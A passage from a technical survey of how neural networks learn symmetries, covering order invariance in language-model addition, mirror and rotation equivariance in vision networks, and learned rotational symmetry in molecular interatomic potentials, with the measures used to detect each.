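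Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested commutativity from models' answers alone. They gave language models, mostly from 2024, 50,000 pairs of additions, a + b and b + a, with numbers of up to 20 digits, and counted the pairs in which a model got one order right and the other wrong. With some randomness in its word choice, Llama 3.1 8B made this kind of error in at least five of ten attempts for 3,232 pairs, but in all ten for only 6. The larger Llama 3.3 70B made it in all ten attempts for 1,771 pairs.

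Yan and colleagues take such failures as evidence that models match patterns instead of applying a general rule. But the number of failures also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time and makes unrelated errors in the two orders gets exactly one order right in 18% of pairs, compared with 0% for a perfect model. The persistent failures do show that the computation depends on order somewhere, because if the two orders produced identical activations before the answer, the model would make the same mistakes in both.

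### Learning that order does not matter

In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lin and Wu (2024) reset the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, to random values and trained it on expressions with six terms. One invented operation gave each combination of terms a randomly chosen answer that stayed the same in any order. For some combinations, the model saw only one ordering in training and was tested on others. It couldn't calculate the answer from the terms, so it had to recognise the combination in its new order and recall the answer it saw in training.

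With enough training data, the model got over 99% of these test questions right. It did no better on ordinary modular addition, which Chang and colleagues take as evidence that it relied on commutativity there too, rather than calculation.

A model could solve both tasks by ignoring position altogether. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues mixed in operations that depend on order, such as one that returns the first term. The model then has to ignore order for some operations and use it for others. They also proved that a transformer can do this by constructing weights that make a hidden state independent of the order of the terms only when the operation is commutative. The proof does not show that training finds those weights.

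They then measured how much the hidden activations varied when the same terms appeared in different orders. As the training set grew and accuracy improved, the activations varied less for addition than for the order-dependent operations. This comparison keeps the terms the same, which the equal-value control does not. But under an order-dependent operation, reordering the terms usually changes the answer as well. The two controls have opposite gaps:

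| What the researchers compare | Same numbers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| a + b and b + a | Yes | Yes |
| a + b and another pair with the same sum (Kvinge and colleagues) | No | Yes |
| Different orders under an order-dependent operation (Chang and colleagues) | Yes | Usually not |

The activations for a + b and b + a could be more similar than those in either control only because the two sums share both their inputs and their answer. A fairer comparison would use pairs of permutations that commute. Composing such a pair in either order uses the same inputs and gives the same answer, but composition is not symmetric in general. Kvinge and colleagues trained networks on permutations, but analysed commutativity only for modular addition.

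GPT-2 also learned that inserting the identity element leaves the result unchanged. This took about 1,000 examples, while commutativity took between 10,000 and 20,000. The result probably differs from that of Kvinge and colleagues because the tests were different. Here the model had already seen every number, and had seen each test expression without the identity element. There are also only six places to insert a term into a five-term expression, but up to 720 ways to order six terms.

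### Where language models lose the order

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers below 100. They found that the models represent a number a as a helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

helix(a) = C·[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

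Here C is a matrix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the activations. A number's position on the circle for T is its remainder when divided by T. For example, 17 is at position 1 for T = 2, position 2 for T = 5 and position 7 for T = 10. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found similar wave patterns across several families of language models.

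When the model GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt. Hidden units in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for a + b, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this account by replacing the real activations with fitted helices and recovered much of the model's preference for the correct answer.

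The helix for a + b is the same for 12 + 30, 30 + 12 and 40 + 2. If Kantamneni and Tegmark's account is right, the order of the inputs disappears in the middle layers, along with every other difference between pairs with the same sum. But at some layers, the activations at the last position also contain separate helices for a and b, and the formulas for individual neurons allow different weights for a and b. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so their account does not explain how the model removes the order.

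In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined this step in Llama 3.1 8B. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that help the model both add numbers and answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Switching off these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

Each neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, one of which first passes through a smooth relative of ReLU. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the number of steps. In one of these neurons, the first sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the number of steps leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Both respond to "six hours after 15:00", but neither responds to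 "fifteen hours after 06:00", although the answer to both is 21:00. The neuron is therefore sensitive to order, and the model produces the answer only by adding the outputs of several neurons.

For ordinary addition, all 28 neurons are mixed, meaning that both of each neuron's weighted sums depend on both numbers. A mixed neuron can still give the two numbers different weights, so it may not respond the same way to a + b and b + a.

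Interchange interventions, which copy part of the activations from one prompt into another, help to locate the change. Just before the layer 18 neurons act, Feucht and colleagues could replace the starting month and get the matching answer more than 95% of the time. Just afterwards, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and the two inputs were largely no longer separate. For ordinary addition, the success rate was only about 60% even before these neurons act, which suggests that the numbers had partly merged earlier.

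### Can one unit respond to both orders?

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a more readable substitute for its hidden layers, made of units called features. For the sum 36 + 59, some features represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" and promoted answers ending in 5.

The input to such a feature is a contribution P from the first number plus a contribution Q from the second. For the last digits 6 and 9, this means that

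[P(6) + Q(9)] + [P(9) + Q(6)] = [P(6) + Q(6)] + [P(9) + Q(9)]

If the feature is active for both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, both brackets on the left are above its threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then be too, so the feature is also active for 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint and use it to explain why a network can't produce a general "sum = 5" feature in one step. For the same reason, a feature that combines two different digits in one step can't respond to both orders without also responding to at least one of the doubles. A network could use a separate feature for each order and combine them later, much like the paired units in the absolute-difference network.

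The multiplying neurons in Llama can avoid this constraint. Suppose one weighted sum counts the sixes in the input and the other counts the nines. Their product is 1 for both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6, but 0 for 6 + 6 (2 × 0) and 9 + 9 (0 × 2). This neuron would be exactly invariant to the order of the inputs in a single step. The architecture allows such a neuron, but nobody has shown that any of Llama's 28 neurons works this way.

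### What similarity leaves unproved

The similarity between the activations for the two orders does not determine whether the outputs match. With a third unit added, the absolute-difference network's activations were (2, 0, 40) and (0, 2, 40), which have a similarity of 0.998. A next layer that subtracted the second entry from the first would still output 2 for one order and −2 for the other. The original two-unit network has a similarity of 0, yet its output is exactly the same for both orders.

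Even unrelated inputs often have similar activations. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compared additions that share one step, such as 154 + 635 and 137 + 611, which both add 1 and 6 in the hundreds place. In layer 15 of a language model, the activations of the neurons for the units digit had an average similarity of 0.84 for sums that shared the units step and 0.72 for random pairs of sums.

A baseline corrects for this kind of background similarity, but it can't show that the network uses what the activations have in common. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see how the answer responds. Such tests have limits too. Feucht and colleagues steered Llama's answers by changing the circles in layer 18, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal. The research company Goodfire describes the same work in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* and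 calls the resulting account compelling but incomplete.

The most complete case comes from a much smaller model, a two-layer transformer that Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained to add modulo 59 in *Assign and Add*. The terms could be numbers or letters, with the value of each letter given earlier in the input. Exoo and colleagues suspected that the hidden units receive V(a) + V(b), where V(a) is the vector that the second attention layer passes on for the number a. This sum is the same for a + b and b + a.

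The actual input to the hidden units had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with V(a) + V(b), and a much lower similarity with the sum for randomly chosen numbers. Exoo and colleagues then removed the rest of the network and fed V(a) + V(b) directly into the hidden units. This reduced network answered 99.94% of the 3,481 number pairs correctly, with about two errors. Because V(a) + V(b) is the same in either order, the reduced network must give the same answer to a + b and b + a.

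The full model also handled orders it had not seen in training. Some letters had never appeared as the first term of an addition, and others had never appeared as the second. When Exoo and colleagues tested letters in those missing positions, the model got 99.6% of the answers right. This test was easier than removing a number altogether, because the model had already learned to look up each letter's value and add the numbers involved.

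## Mirrored and rotated images in the hidden layers of vision networks

In a convolutional layer, one filter's responses at every position in the image form a map called a channel. Mirroring the image can move each response to the mirrored position within its channel, and it can also swap responses between channels. For example, an edge that leans right will lean left in the mirrored image, so a different filter responds to it. The filters for right-leaning and left-leaning edges are paired units, repeated at every position.

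Mirroring or rotating an image can change the activations in a network's hidden layers. Researchers look for these changes by comparing the activations for the original and transformed images directly, by fitting a linear map from one set to the other, or by searching for a reordering of channels that matches filters with their mirrored versions.

### Comparing activations directly

The simplest measure is the distance between the activations for an image x and for its transformed copy g·x, relative to their size:

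‖h(x) − h(g·x)‖ / (½‖h(x)‖ + ½‖h(g·x)‖)

Bökman and Kahl apply this ratio to a network's outputs and call it the invariance error. In a hidden layer, it detects only invariance, not equivariance. For example, the ratio is 1.41 for the two input orders of the absolute-difference network, even though the layer is exactly equivariant.

To measure equivariance, researchers have to allow for how the channels are expected to change with the image. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) rotate the channels for the original image and compare them with the channels for the rotated image. They score each channel by its similarity to the best-matching channel anywhere in the layer.

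They measure similarity by correlation, because cosine similarity depends on the average activation. The lists (0, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0, but adding 10 to every entry raises it to 0.995. The correlation is −1 in both cases. Across the layers of a 44-layer network, the size of the activations had a correlation of 0.63 with cosine-based scores, but only 0.11 with correlation-based scores.

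In a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, rotation equivariance was much higher than rotation invariance in the early and middle layers. Different channels had rotated versions of the same filter. But these layers were about as equivariant when the training digits were all upright, so their equivariance did not come from a rotation symmetry in the task. Edges and strokes occur in many orientations even in upright images, which may be enough to produce such filters.

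Taking the best match for each channel favours wide layers, since they offer more candidates and several channels can be matched to the same one. Bruintjes and colleagues found more translation equivariance in narrower networks, the opposite of what this bias would produce.

### Fitting a linear map

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a single map M such that h(g·x) ≈ M·h(x) for every image x. The test is informative because M must be linear, apart from an added constant.

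They studied AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. Their map first moves each response to its new position and then mixes the channels at neighbouring positions. To test it, they gave the network a transformed image, used the map to undo the transformation in one hidden layer, and let the remaining layers classify the result. AlexNet's error on normal images was 43%. The errors on transformed images were:

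| Layer where the map acts | Left-right mirroring | Up-down mirroring | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| First | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Third | 45% | 46% | 47% |
| Fifth | 44% | 51% | 53% |

AlexNet usually misclassified upside-down photographs, but a linear correction after the first layer fully restored its accuracy. The early layers are therefore close to equivariant to turning an image upside down, even though the network's final output is not invariant to it. At the fifth layer, a linear correction no longer fully restored accuracy. Left-right mirroring needs no correction because the output is almost invariant to it.

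Lenc and Vedaldi also measured the share of channels that the map could leave unchanged without much loss of accuracy. For left-right mirroring, this share rose from 54% in the first layer to almost 100% in the fifth, while for up-down mirroring it fell from 55% to 18%. The deep layers had become invariant to left-right mirroring but not to up-down mirroring.

In the deeper layers, maps fitted to produce correct labels worked better than maps fitted to reproduce the activations. A low error therefore shows that the later layers can use the corrected activations, but the correction may still be inexact. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) adds that the method requires a separate optimisation, handles only affine transformations (such as rotations, shifts and changes of scale), and gives results that are hard to interpret.

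### Merging a network with its mirror image

A general linear map can mix units, but ReLU allows only reordering and positive rescaling. Bökman and Kahl therefore searched for reorderings, in all layers of a network at once:

1. Copy the network and mirror every filter left to right.
2. Reorder the copy's channels so that each one responds to the training images as similarly as possible to its counterpart in the original.
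3. Average the weights of the two networks.
4. Measure the accuracy of the merged network.

The barrier is the relative loss of accuracy:

barrier = (average accuracy of the two networks − accuracy of the merged network) / average accuracy of the two networks

If both networks are 80.3% accurate and the merged one is 75.9% accurate, the barrier is 4.4/80.3, or about 0.055.

The absolute-difference network shows why this tests for paired units. Its two hidden units have incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Swapping the inputs, which is equivalent to mirroring, changes these to (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Exchanging the two units then restores the original weights, so averaging them with the originals changes nothing and the barrier is 0. Without the exchange, the averaged weights are all 0 and the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

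A barrier of 0 does not quite prove that units are paired. The earlier four-unit network for x1 + x2 has no paired units, but averaging each unit with its own swapped version still gives a network that computes x1 + x2.

Bökman and Kahl trained about 20 networks of each of several types on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some had an invariance loss, a penalty for giving different outputs to an image and its mirrored copy:

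| Training | Accuracy | Invariance error | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirrored images | 87.9% | 0.410 | 0.050 |
| Mirrored images | 90.1% | 0.282 | 0.040 |
| Mirrored images and invariance loss | 89.2% | 0.063 | 0.0019 |
| Mirror symmetry built into every layer | 89.9% | almost 0 | 0.0009 |

The last barrier would be exactly 0 if the procedure always found the right reordering, so 0.0019 is close to the lowest value it can detect. The invariance loss acts only on the outputs, yet it produced hidden layers that are almost exactly equivariant. In one of these networks, each of the 64 first-layer filters is nearly symmetric or has a nearly exact mirrored copy.

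The evidence for ordinary augmentation is weaker. A network trained with it merges only somewhat more easily with its mirrored self (a barrier of 0.040) than with a separately trained network (0.051). With the invariance loss, the barrier to merging with the mirrored self is about 20 times lower than the barrier to merging with a separately trained network (0.037).

Bökman and Kahl expected some pairing even from augmentation alone. If mirrored images are as common as the originals, training is as likely to produce a network's mirrored copy as the network itself. According to an earlier conjecture, most networks trained on the same data can be merged without loss once their channels are matched. If that is true, a network should also merge with its mirrored copy.

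### Self-supervised networks

The results are less clear for larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Bökman and Kahl compared supervised networks, which learn from labeled images, with self-supervised ones, which learn from images without labels. The self-supervised methods they tested train a network to represent altered copies of an image, including mirrored ones, similarly.

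| Training | Invariance error | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, older recipe | 0.228 | 0.038 |
| Supervised, newer recipe | 0.284 | 0.055 |
| Supervised, older recipe with invariance loss | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| MoCo-v3 (self-supervised) | 0.160 | 0.081 |
| BYOL (self-supervised) | 0.292 | 0.118 |
| SimSiam (self-supervised) | 0.174 | 0.121 |
| DINO (self-supervised) | 0.169 | 0.166 |

MoCo-v3, SimSiam and DINO have lower invariance errors than the two ordinary supervised networks but higher barriers. So a more invariant output does not always come with more closely paired layers, at least by the barrier measure.

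Self-supervised networks might also be harder to merge with any other network. Merging two separately trained supervised networks lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points, compared with 2.9 and 4.4 points for merging each ordinary supervised network with its mirrored version. Merging a self-supervised network with its mirrored version lowers accuracy by 6 to 12 points, but there is no baseline from merging two separate self-supervised networks.

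Image width also affects the results because some layers sample every second position, starting at the left edge. If the width is even, such as the usual 224 pixels, these layers never sample the right edge, so they sample different parts of the image when it is mirrored. For the network trained with the invariance loss, changing the width to 225 pixels lowered the invariance error from 0.070 to 0.002 and the barrier from 0.005 to 0.00007, so most of the remaining asymmetry had come from the sampling grid.

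### Sign flips, bypasses and attention heads

Shahverdi and colleagues looked for the structures that their layerwise equivariance theorem predicts. They trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. Some networks classified the images and others were autoencoders, trained to reproduce their input. In the second half of training, they added a penalty to encourage the classifiers to be invariant, and the autoencoders equivariant, under left-right mirroring.

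The first layer's activation function was either tanh or GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. With tanh, many of the 64 first-layer filters were symmetric or had a mirrored copy. Others had a mirrored copy with the sign of every weight flipped, so mirroring the image gives each unit the negative of its partner's original activation. The theory allows these sign flips for tanh.

With GELU, and especially in the autoencoder, many filters instead had a copy with flipped signs but no mirroring. GELU, like ReLU, satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so such a pair can pass z through the activation function unchanged. This helps an autoencoder, whose output should equal its input, and allows the network to be equivariant without pairing mirrored filters.

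To measure the effect, Shahverdi and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations for an image to those for its mirrored copy. They used 100,000 images of random noise to fit the map and another 100,000 to test it. They also repeated the test with up-down mirroring, which the penalty did not cover. These are the median relative errors:

| Stage | Mirroring | Autoencoder, tanh | Autoencoder, GELU | Classifier, tanh | Classifier, GELU |
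|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first activation function | Left-right | 0.029 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.19 |
| After the first activation function | Up-down | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| After the next weighted sums | Left-right | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.064 |
| After the next weighted sums | Up-down | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The up-down rows show that the layers' regularity depends on the direction of mirroring. In the tanh classifier, the first-layer error is about six times larger for up-down mirroring. The difference is smaller in the autoencoders, partly because the task of reproducing an image is also symmetric under up-down mirroring.

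The autoencoder's first GELU layer looks far from equivariant, with an error of 0.40, but the error falls to 0.11 after the next weighted sum, which is needed to combine σ(z) with σ(−z). Measuring only the first layer would miss most of the equivariance.

Shahverdi and colleagues replaced the first layer of another autoencoder with an attention layer that had eight heads. When they mirrored an image, most heads' attention patterns were approximately mirrored too. The first and fifth heads also exchanged patterns, so attention heads can be paired in the same way as single units. These experiments illustrate the effect but do not survey typical networks. The networks performed modestly, and a very strong weight decay made the filters easier to recognise.

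### How the layers change with depth

*SEIS* measures equivariance and invariance separately, without assuming in advance how a layer's maps change when the image is transformed. It treats the positions in the maps as variables and collects their values over many images and channels. Canonical correlation analysis then finds weighted combinations of positions for the original images that correlate most strongly with weighted combinations for the transformed images. The equivariance score is the average of these correlations. The invariance score is high only if the paired combinations also use the same positions with the same weights.

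The transformations were small, with rotations of up to 15 degrees, shifts of up to 5% of the image's width and modest changes in scale. In ResNet-101, a deep convolutional classifier, the equivariance score fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end. The invariance score stayed low in the middle layers and reached 0.14 at the output. In a smaller network, the pattern across layers settled within the first ten passes through the training data.

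Other measures also show equivariance falling with depth in convolutional classifiers. Lenc and Vedaldi's linear maps worked less well in deeper layers, and Bruintjes and colleagues found that scores fell until the final stage, where pooling averages each channel over all positions. In a vision transformer, however, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention, the *SEIS* equivariance score rose from 0.44 to about 0.59 and then fell to 0.47. Its invariance score never exceeded about 0.06. In networks that label every pixel, equivariance can recover in the later layers when skip connections bring back detailed maps from earlier ones.

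A layer's equivariance score can fall without the layer losing information. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tested the score on a network that is exactly equivariant by design but whose features move between channels when the image rotates. Because the score compares each channel with itself, it counted the moved information as lost. The same problem would affect the paired filters in the mirror experiments, so some of the decline with depth may come from channels exchanging responses.

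### What augmentation changes

Augmentation raised both *SEIS* scores. In the deep layers of an 18-layer classifier, equivariance was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without it. Invariance in the deepest layer was 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without. The training and test transformations came from the same range, so these results do not show whether augmentation also raises the scores for larger transformations.

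Schlesinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares two tables of similarities between all pairs of images in a layer, one for the original images and one for the transformed images. CKA is 1 when the tables match up to scale, which happens whenever the transformation only reorders the activations or rotates them as vectors. Augmentation raised CKA in the final layer on most tasks, including image recognition and fluid-flow prediction. Colouring black-and-white images was an exception, perhaps because that task depends more on texture than on position.

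CKA can also miss increases in equivariance error. When Schlesinger and colleagues crudely reduced the resolution of the activations in an equivariant network, the true equivariance error rose from 0.134 to 0.217, but CKA stayed at 0.999. The reduction changed every activation slightly but left the similarities between images, which CKA compares, almost intact.

Augmentation also affects how a network represents unaltered images. In *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, He, Williams and Harvey (2026) trained networks from the same random starting weights with different types and strengths of augmentation. They compared the networks' responses to 10,000 unaltered test images, ignoring any overall rotation, reflection or rescaling of the responses. As augmentation grew stronger, the representations moved along an orderly path, and a linear model could predict from the responses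 alone how strong the training noise had been.

Different types of augmentation, such as rotation, cropping and added noise, moved the representations in different directions. The angles between these directions were about 60 to 81 degrees. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would be almost exactly perpendicular, so the effects overlap somewhat. Weak noise changed the representations no more than starting with different random weights did. These results show that augmentation has a systematic effect, but they don't show that it makes a layer invariant, because the test images were unaltered.

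### Small shifts and the Lie derivative

The Lie derivative measures how quickly equivariance breaks down as a transformation begins. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, transform the input by a small amount t, undo the transformation on the output, and calculate the rate of change:

Lf(x) = d/dt [g_t⁻¹·f(g_t·x)] at t = 0

If f is equivariant, the two transformations cancel and the derivative is 0. If the output should be invariant, it needs no inverse transformation, and the derivative is the rate at which the output changes. For rotations of the plane, the function x² + y² has a Lie derivative of 0 everywhere. The derivative of x² is −2xy, which is −2 at (1, 1) but 0 at (1, 0). Because the derivative can vary between inputs, researchers have to average its size over many of them.

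The chain rule of calculus splits the total into one contribution per layer. Each contribution is the layer's own error, amplified or reduced by the layers after it.

Gruver and colleagues measured translation equivariance in 410 trained image classifiers. More accurate models tended to be more equivariant. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly, and some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. Tests with shifts of up to ten pixels showed similar trends.

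This is surprising because convolution is supposed to guarantee translation equivariance. The guarantee covers only shifts by whole pixels in layers that keep their full resolution. Suppose a layer keeps every second value of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. It outputs 0, 0, 0, but if the input shifts by one position, it outputs 1, 1, 1. This effect, called aliasing, occurs when a grid is too coarse for the detail in a signal. ReLU and similar functions can also cause it by creating sharp corners that the grid cannot represent. In transformers, the largest share of the error came from cutting the image into patches.

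Larger models, more training data and better training methods reduced the error more than an architectural fix for aliasing did. The error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on unfamiliar kinds of image, so learned equivariance may not extend far beyond the training data.

Bruintjes and colleagues found that convolutional networks were more equivariant than transformers in their intermediate layers. This is compatible with the finding by Gruver and colleagues, who compared final outputs, because a transformer's later layers can remove irregular changes that are present in its middle layers.

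### Layers that ignore almost everything

A layer that gives the same activations for every image would get a perfect score on several of these tests. The distance between the activations for an image and its mirrored copy would be 0, as would the Lie derivative for an invariant output, and a linear map would fit exactly. The merging barrier would also be 0 for a network that always gives the same answer, since merging could not make it less accurate. Bökman and Kahl discarded training runs that ended at 10% accuracy, the level of guessing on CIFAR-10.

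Schlesinger and colleagues demonstrated the problem with networks that process sets of points in the plane. They compared CKA with a version of the Lie derivative error that divides by the size of the features. Lower numbers should mean greater equivariance:

| Network | Lie derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation symmetry built in | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trained with augmentation | 0.37 | 0.009 |
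| Trained without augmentation | 0.64 | 0.042 |
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.460 |

The Lie derivative ranked the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first. The untrained network's features barely varied with the input, so they barely changed under rotation either. The exactly equivariant network scored badly because the calculation used the wrong rule for how its features should change. Neither problem seriously affects the survey of 410 classifiers, because the classifiers' outputs clearly depend on the image and should be invariant.

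Comparing mirroring with other changes helps to identify this kind of insensitivity. If a layer's activations differ by 10% between a photograph and its mirrored copy but by only 11% between unrelated photographs, the layer is insensitive to almost all changes, not just mirroring. Up-down mirroring is a stricter comparison because it keeps the same pixels and changes only their arrangement. The contrast between left-right and up-down mirroring in AlexNet and the tanh classifier is therefore stronger evidence than a low error alone.

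The deep layers of a classifier may produce similar activations for all photographs of cats, so a photograph and its mirrored copy may match only because they share a label. To test for mirror invariance, researchers can check whether the mirrored pair's activations are more similar than those of two different cat photographs. This comparison is similar to the equal-value control for addition.

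## Molecular models that learn rotation from rotated examples

Molecules offer a stricter test of learned symmetry than photographs because physics makes their symmetries exact. Rotating a molecule in empty space leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces on its atoms along with it.

Two atoms joined by a springy bond have energy ½(r − 1)², where r is the distance between them. At r = 2 the energy is 0.5, and the bond pulls the second atom towards the first with a force of 1. If the bond lies along the x-axis, the force on the second atom is (−1, 0, 0). After a quarter turn that puts the bond along the y-axis, the energy is still 0.5, but the force is (0, −1, 0). The energy is invariant and the force is equivariant. The same holds for any molecule, because the force on an atom points in the direction of movement that lowers the energy fastest, which turns with the molecule.

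Chemists train networks called interatomic potentials to predict energies and forces from the positions of atoms, which is much faster than a quantum-mechanical calculation. If a network predicts only the energy, the forces can be calculated by differentiation, and they rotate correctly if the energy is invariant. Other networks predict the forces as a separate output and have to learn how they rotate. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* that predicting forces this way is two to three times as fast.

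### Which symmetries a network can learn from copies

Many interatomic potentials have rotational symmetry built into every layer. Their hidden features are scalars, vectors and more complicated geometric objects, and the layers combine them only in ways that preserve how they rotate. Combining features this way takes a lot of computation. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues point out in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) that in a simple implementation, the amount of computation grows with the sixth power of the highest angular order, which measures how finely a feature varies with direction. Doubling the order therefore multiplies the computation by 64.

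The alternative is to drop the constraint and use data augmentation, turning the forces along with each rotated copy. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many copies each symmetry would need if the energy can change noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångström (an ångström is roughly the width of a hydrogen atom):

- **Rotation:** about 20,000. An atom 4 ångströms from the centre can sit anywhere on a sphere of about 201 square ångströms, which holds about 20,000 patches measuring 0.1 by 0.1.
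- **Inversion through a point:** 2.
- **Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms:** 30!, or about 10³².
- **Shifting an isolated molecule:** infinitely many.

Nearly all current models therefore build in the symmetries for shifting and reordering atoms, and some learn rotation from the data. The figure for rotation overstates the difficulty, because a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. But according to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), the symmetry error that remains with randomly rotated copies shrinks only as the inverse square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

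### The equivariance error

Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, introduce two measures for models of this kind. The equivariance error applies to outputs. Rotate the input, run the network, and turn the output back to the original orientation. An exactly equivariant network gives the same result for every rotation, and the equivariance error is the spread of the results:

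equivariance error = √( average over g of ‖ρ(g)⁻¹·f(g·x) − m‖² )

Here f(g·x) is the output for the rotated input, ρ(g) is the matrix that describes how the output should rotate, and m is the average of the outputs after they are rotated back. For an invariant output such as energy, ρ(g) is 1, so no output needs to be rotated back.

The definition also applies to swapping two inputs. Suppose a network that should add two numbers outputs 5 for (3, 1) and 3 for (1, 3). The average is 4 and the equivariance error is 1. If the target is instead x1 − x2, swapping the inputs should flip the sign of the output. Suppose the network outputs 2 for (3, 1) and −1 for (1, 3). Reversing the sign of the second output gives 1, so the average is 1.5 and the equivariance error is 0.5.

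Like several of the image measures, the equivariance error gives a perfect score to a network that always outputs zero.

### Splitting activations into an even and an odd part

Domina and colleagues use a second measure, the character projection, for hidden layers because nobody knows in advance how those layers' activations should transform. It splits a layer's activity into irreps, the basic patterns of change under the group.

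The group with one swap, s, has two irreps. In one, the swap changes nothing, and in the other, it flips the sign. Any activations h split accordingly:

- even part = (h(x) + h(s·x)) / 2
- odd part = (h(x) − h(s·x)) / 2

The character projection for each irrep is the squared length of its part. The two projections add up to the average squared length of the activations over both input orders. For the input (3, 1), three of the small networks from earlier sections split like this:

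| Hidden layer | h(3, 1) | h(1, 3) | Even part | Odd part | Odd share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, one unit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Absolute difference, two units | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 50% |
| One unit, ReLU(x1) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 20% |

Half the activity in the absolute-difference network is odd, but its output is exactly invariant because the output layer adds the two units. The even part contributes 1 + 1 = 2, and the odd part contributes 1 − 1 = 0.

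The unit ReLU(x1) follows no fixed rule under the swap, but character projections split its activations just as neatly. They can split any activations this way, including those of a lookup table. They therefore show which patterns of change a layer contains, but not whether the layer is equivariant.

For a general group, the projection for an irrep α is

B_α = d² · average over g of ‖ average over k of χ(k⁻¹)·h(k·g·x) ‖²

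where d is the size of the irrep's matrices and χ is their trace. For the swap, d is 1, and χ is 1 and 1 for the even irrep or 1 and −1 for the odd one, which gives the formulas above.

The irreps of rotations in space have angular orders 0, 1, 2 and so on. Order 0 is a scalar, which rotation does not change, and order 1 is a vector, such as a force. Higher orders vary faster with direction. Each order also has a proper and a pseudo version, which behave differently under inversion. A pseudoscalar, for example, is unchanged by rotation but changes sign in a mirror.

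### Inside the Point-Edge Transformer

The Point-Edge Transformer (PET) is an interatomic potential with no built-in rotational symmetry. It treats each line from an atom to a neighbour as a separate item, called an edge, and uses attention to combine the edges around each atom. Domina and colleagues trained a PET model for 2,000 passes through a varied set of molecules and materials, which they rotated at random. The model predicted energy, forces and stress (how a material's energy changes when it is stretched or sheared). It output the forces and stress directly, so it had to learn how they rotate with the atoms.

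| Output | Angular orders in the target | Median ratio of equivariance error to model error |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0 | 10% |
| Forces | 1 | 31% |
| Stress | 0 and 2 | 26% |

The asymmetry reduces accuracy less than these ratios suggest. Over all orientations, the squared model error equals the squared error of the averaged prediction m plus the squared equivariance error. At a ratio of 31%, perfect symmetry would lower the error by only about 5%.

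The hidden layers are much less symmetric than the outputs. The first embeddings contain only orders 0 and 1, because they encode distances and directions. A nonlinear layer then creates higher orders, much as squaring cos θ produces a cos 2θ term. Pseudo components appear only after attention has combined several edges. Scalars dominate many layers, even before training, but the last hidden layer develops components that are unnecessary for predicting the target, and they remain until the end of training.

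The readout, the final set of weighted sums, removes most of these. It is linear, so it cannot create an irrep that the last hidden layer lacks, but it can make unwanted ones cancel, as the equal output weights do in the absolute-difference network.

The outputs acquired their symmetry at different times. For about the first 20 passes, they were mostly scalar, whatever the target. Then the force output switched abruptly to order 1, and the non-scalar part of the energy output fell almost to zero. The order-2 part of the stress appeared only around pass 200. The scalar part of the stress had a very low equivariance error at the start, because its first predictions were close to zero, and a higher error later.

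### Retraining the readout

If the readout does the filtering, a better readout might filter more. Domina and colleagues froze the rest of the network and chose new readout weights to minimise

(prediction error)² + γ·(equivariance error)²

where γ sets the importance of symmetry. Since the readout is linear, the best weights have an exact formula, and computing them takes one sweep over the training set.

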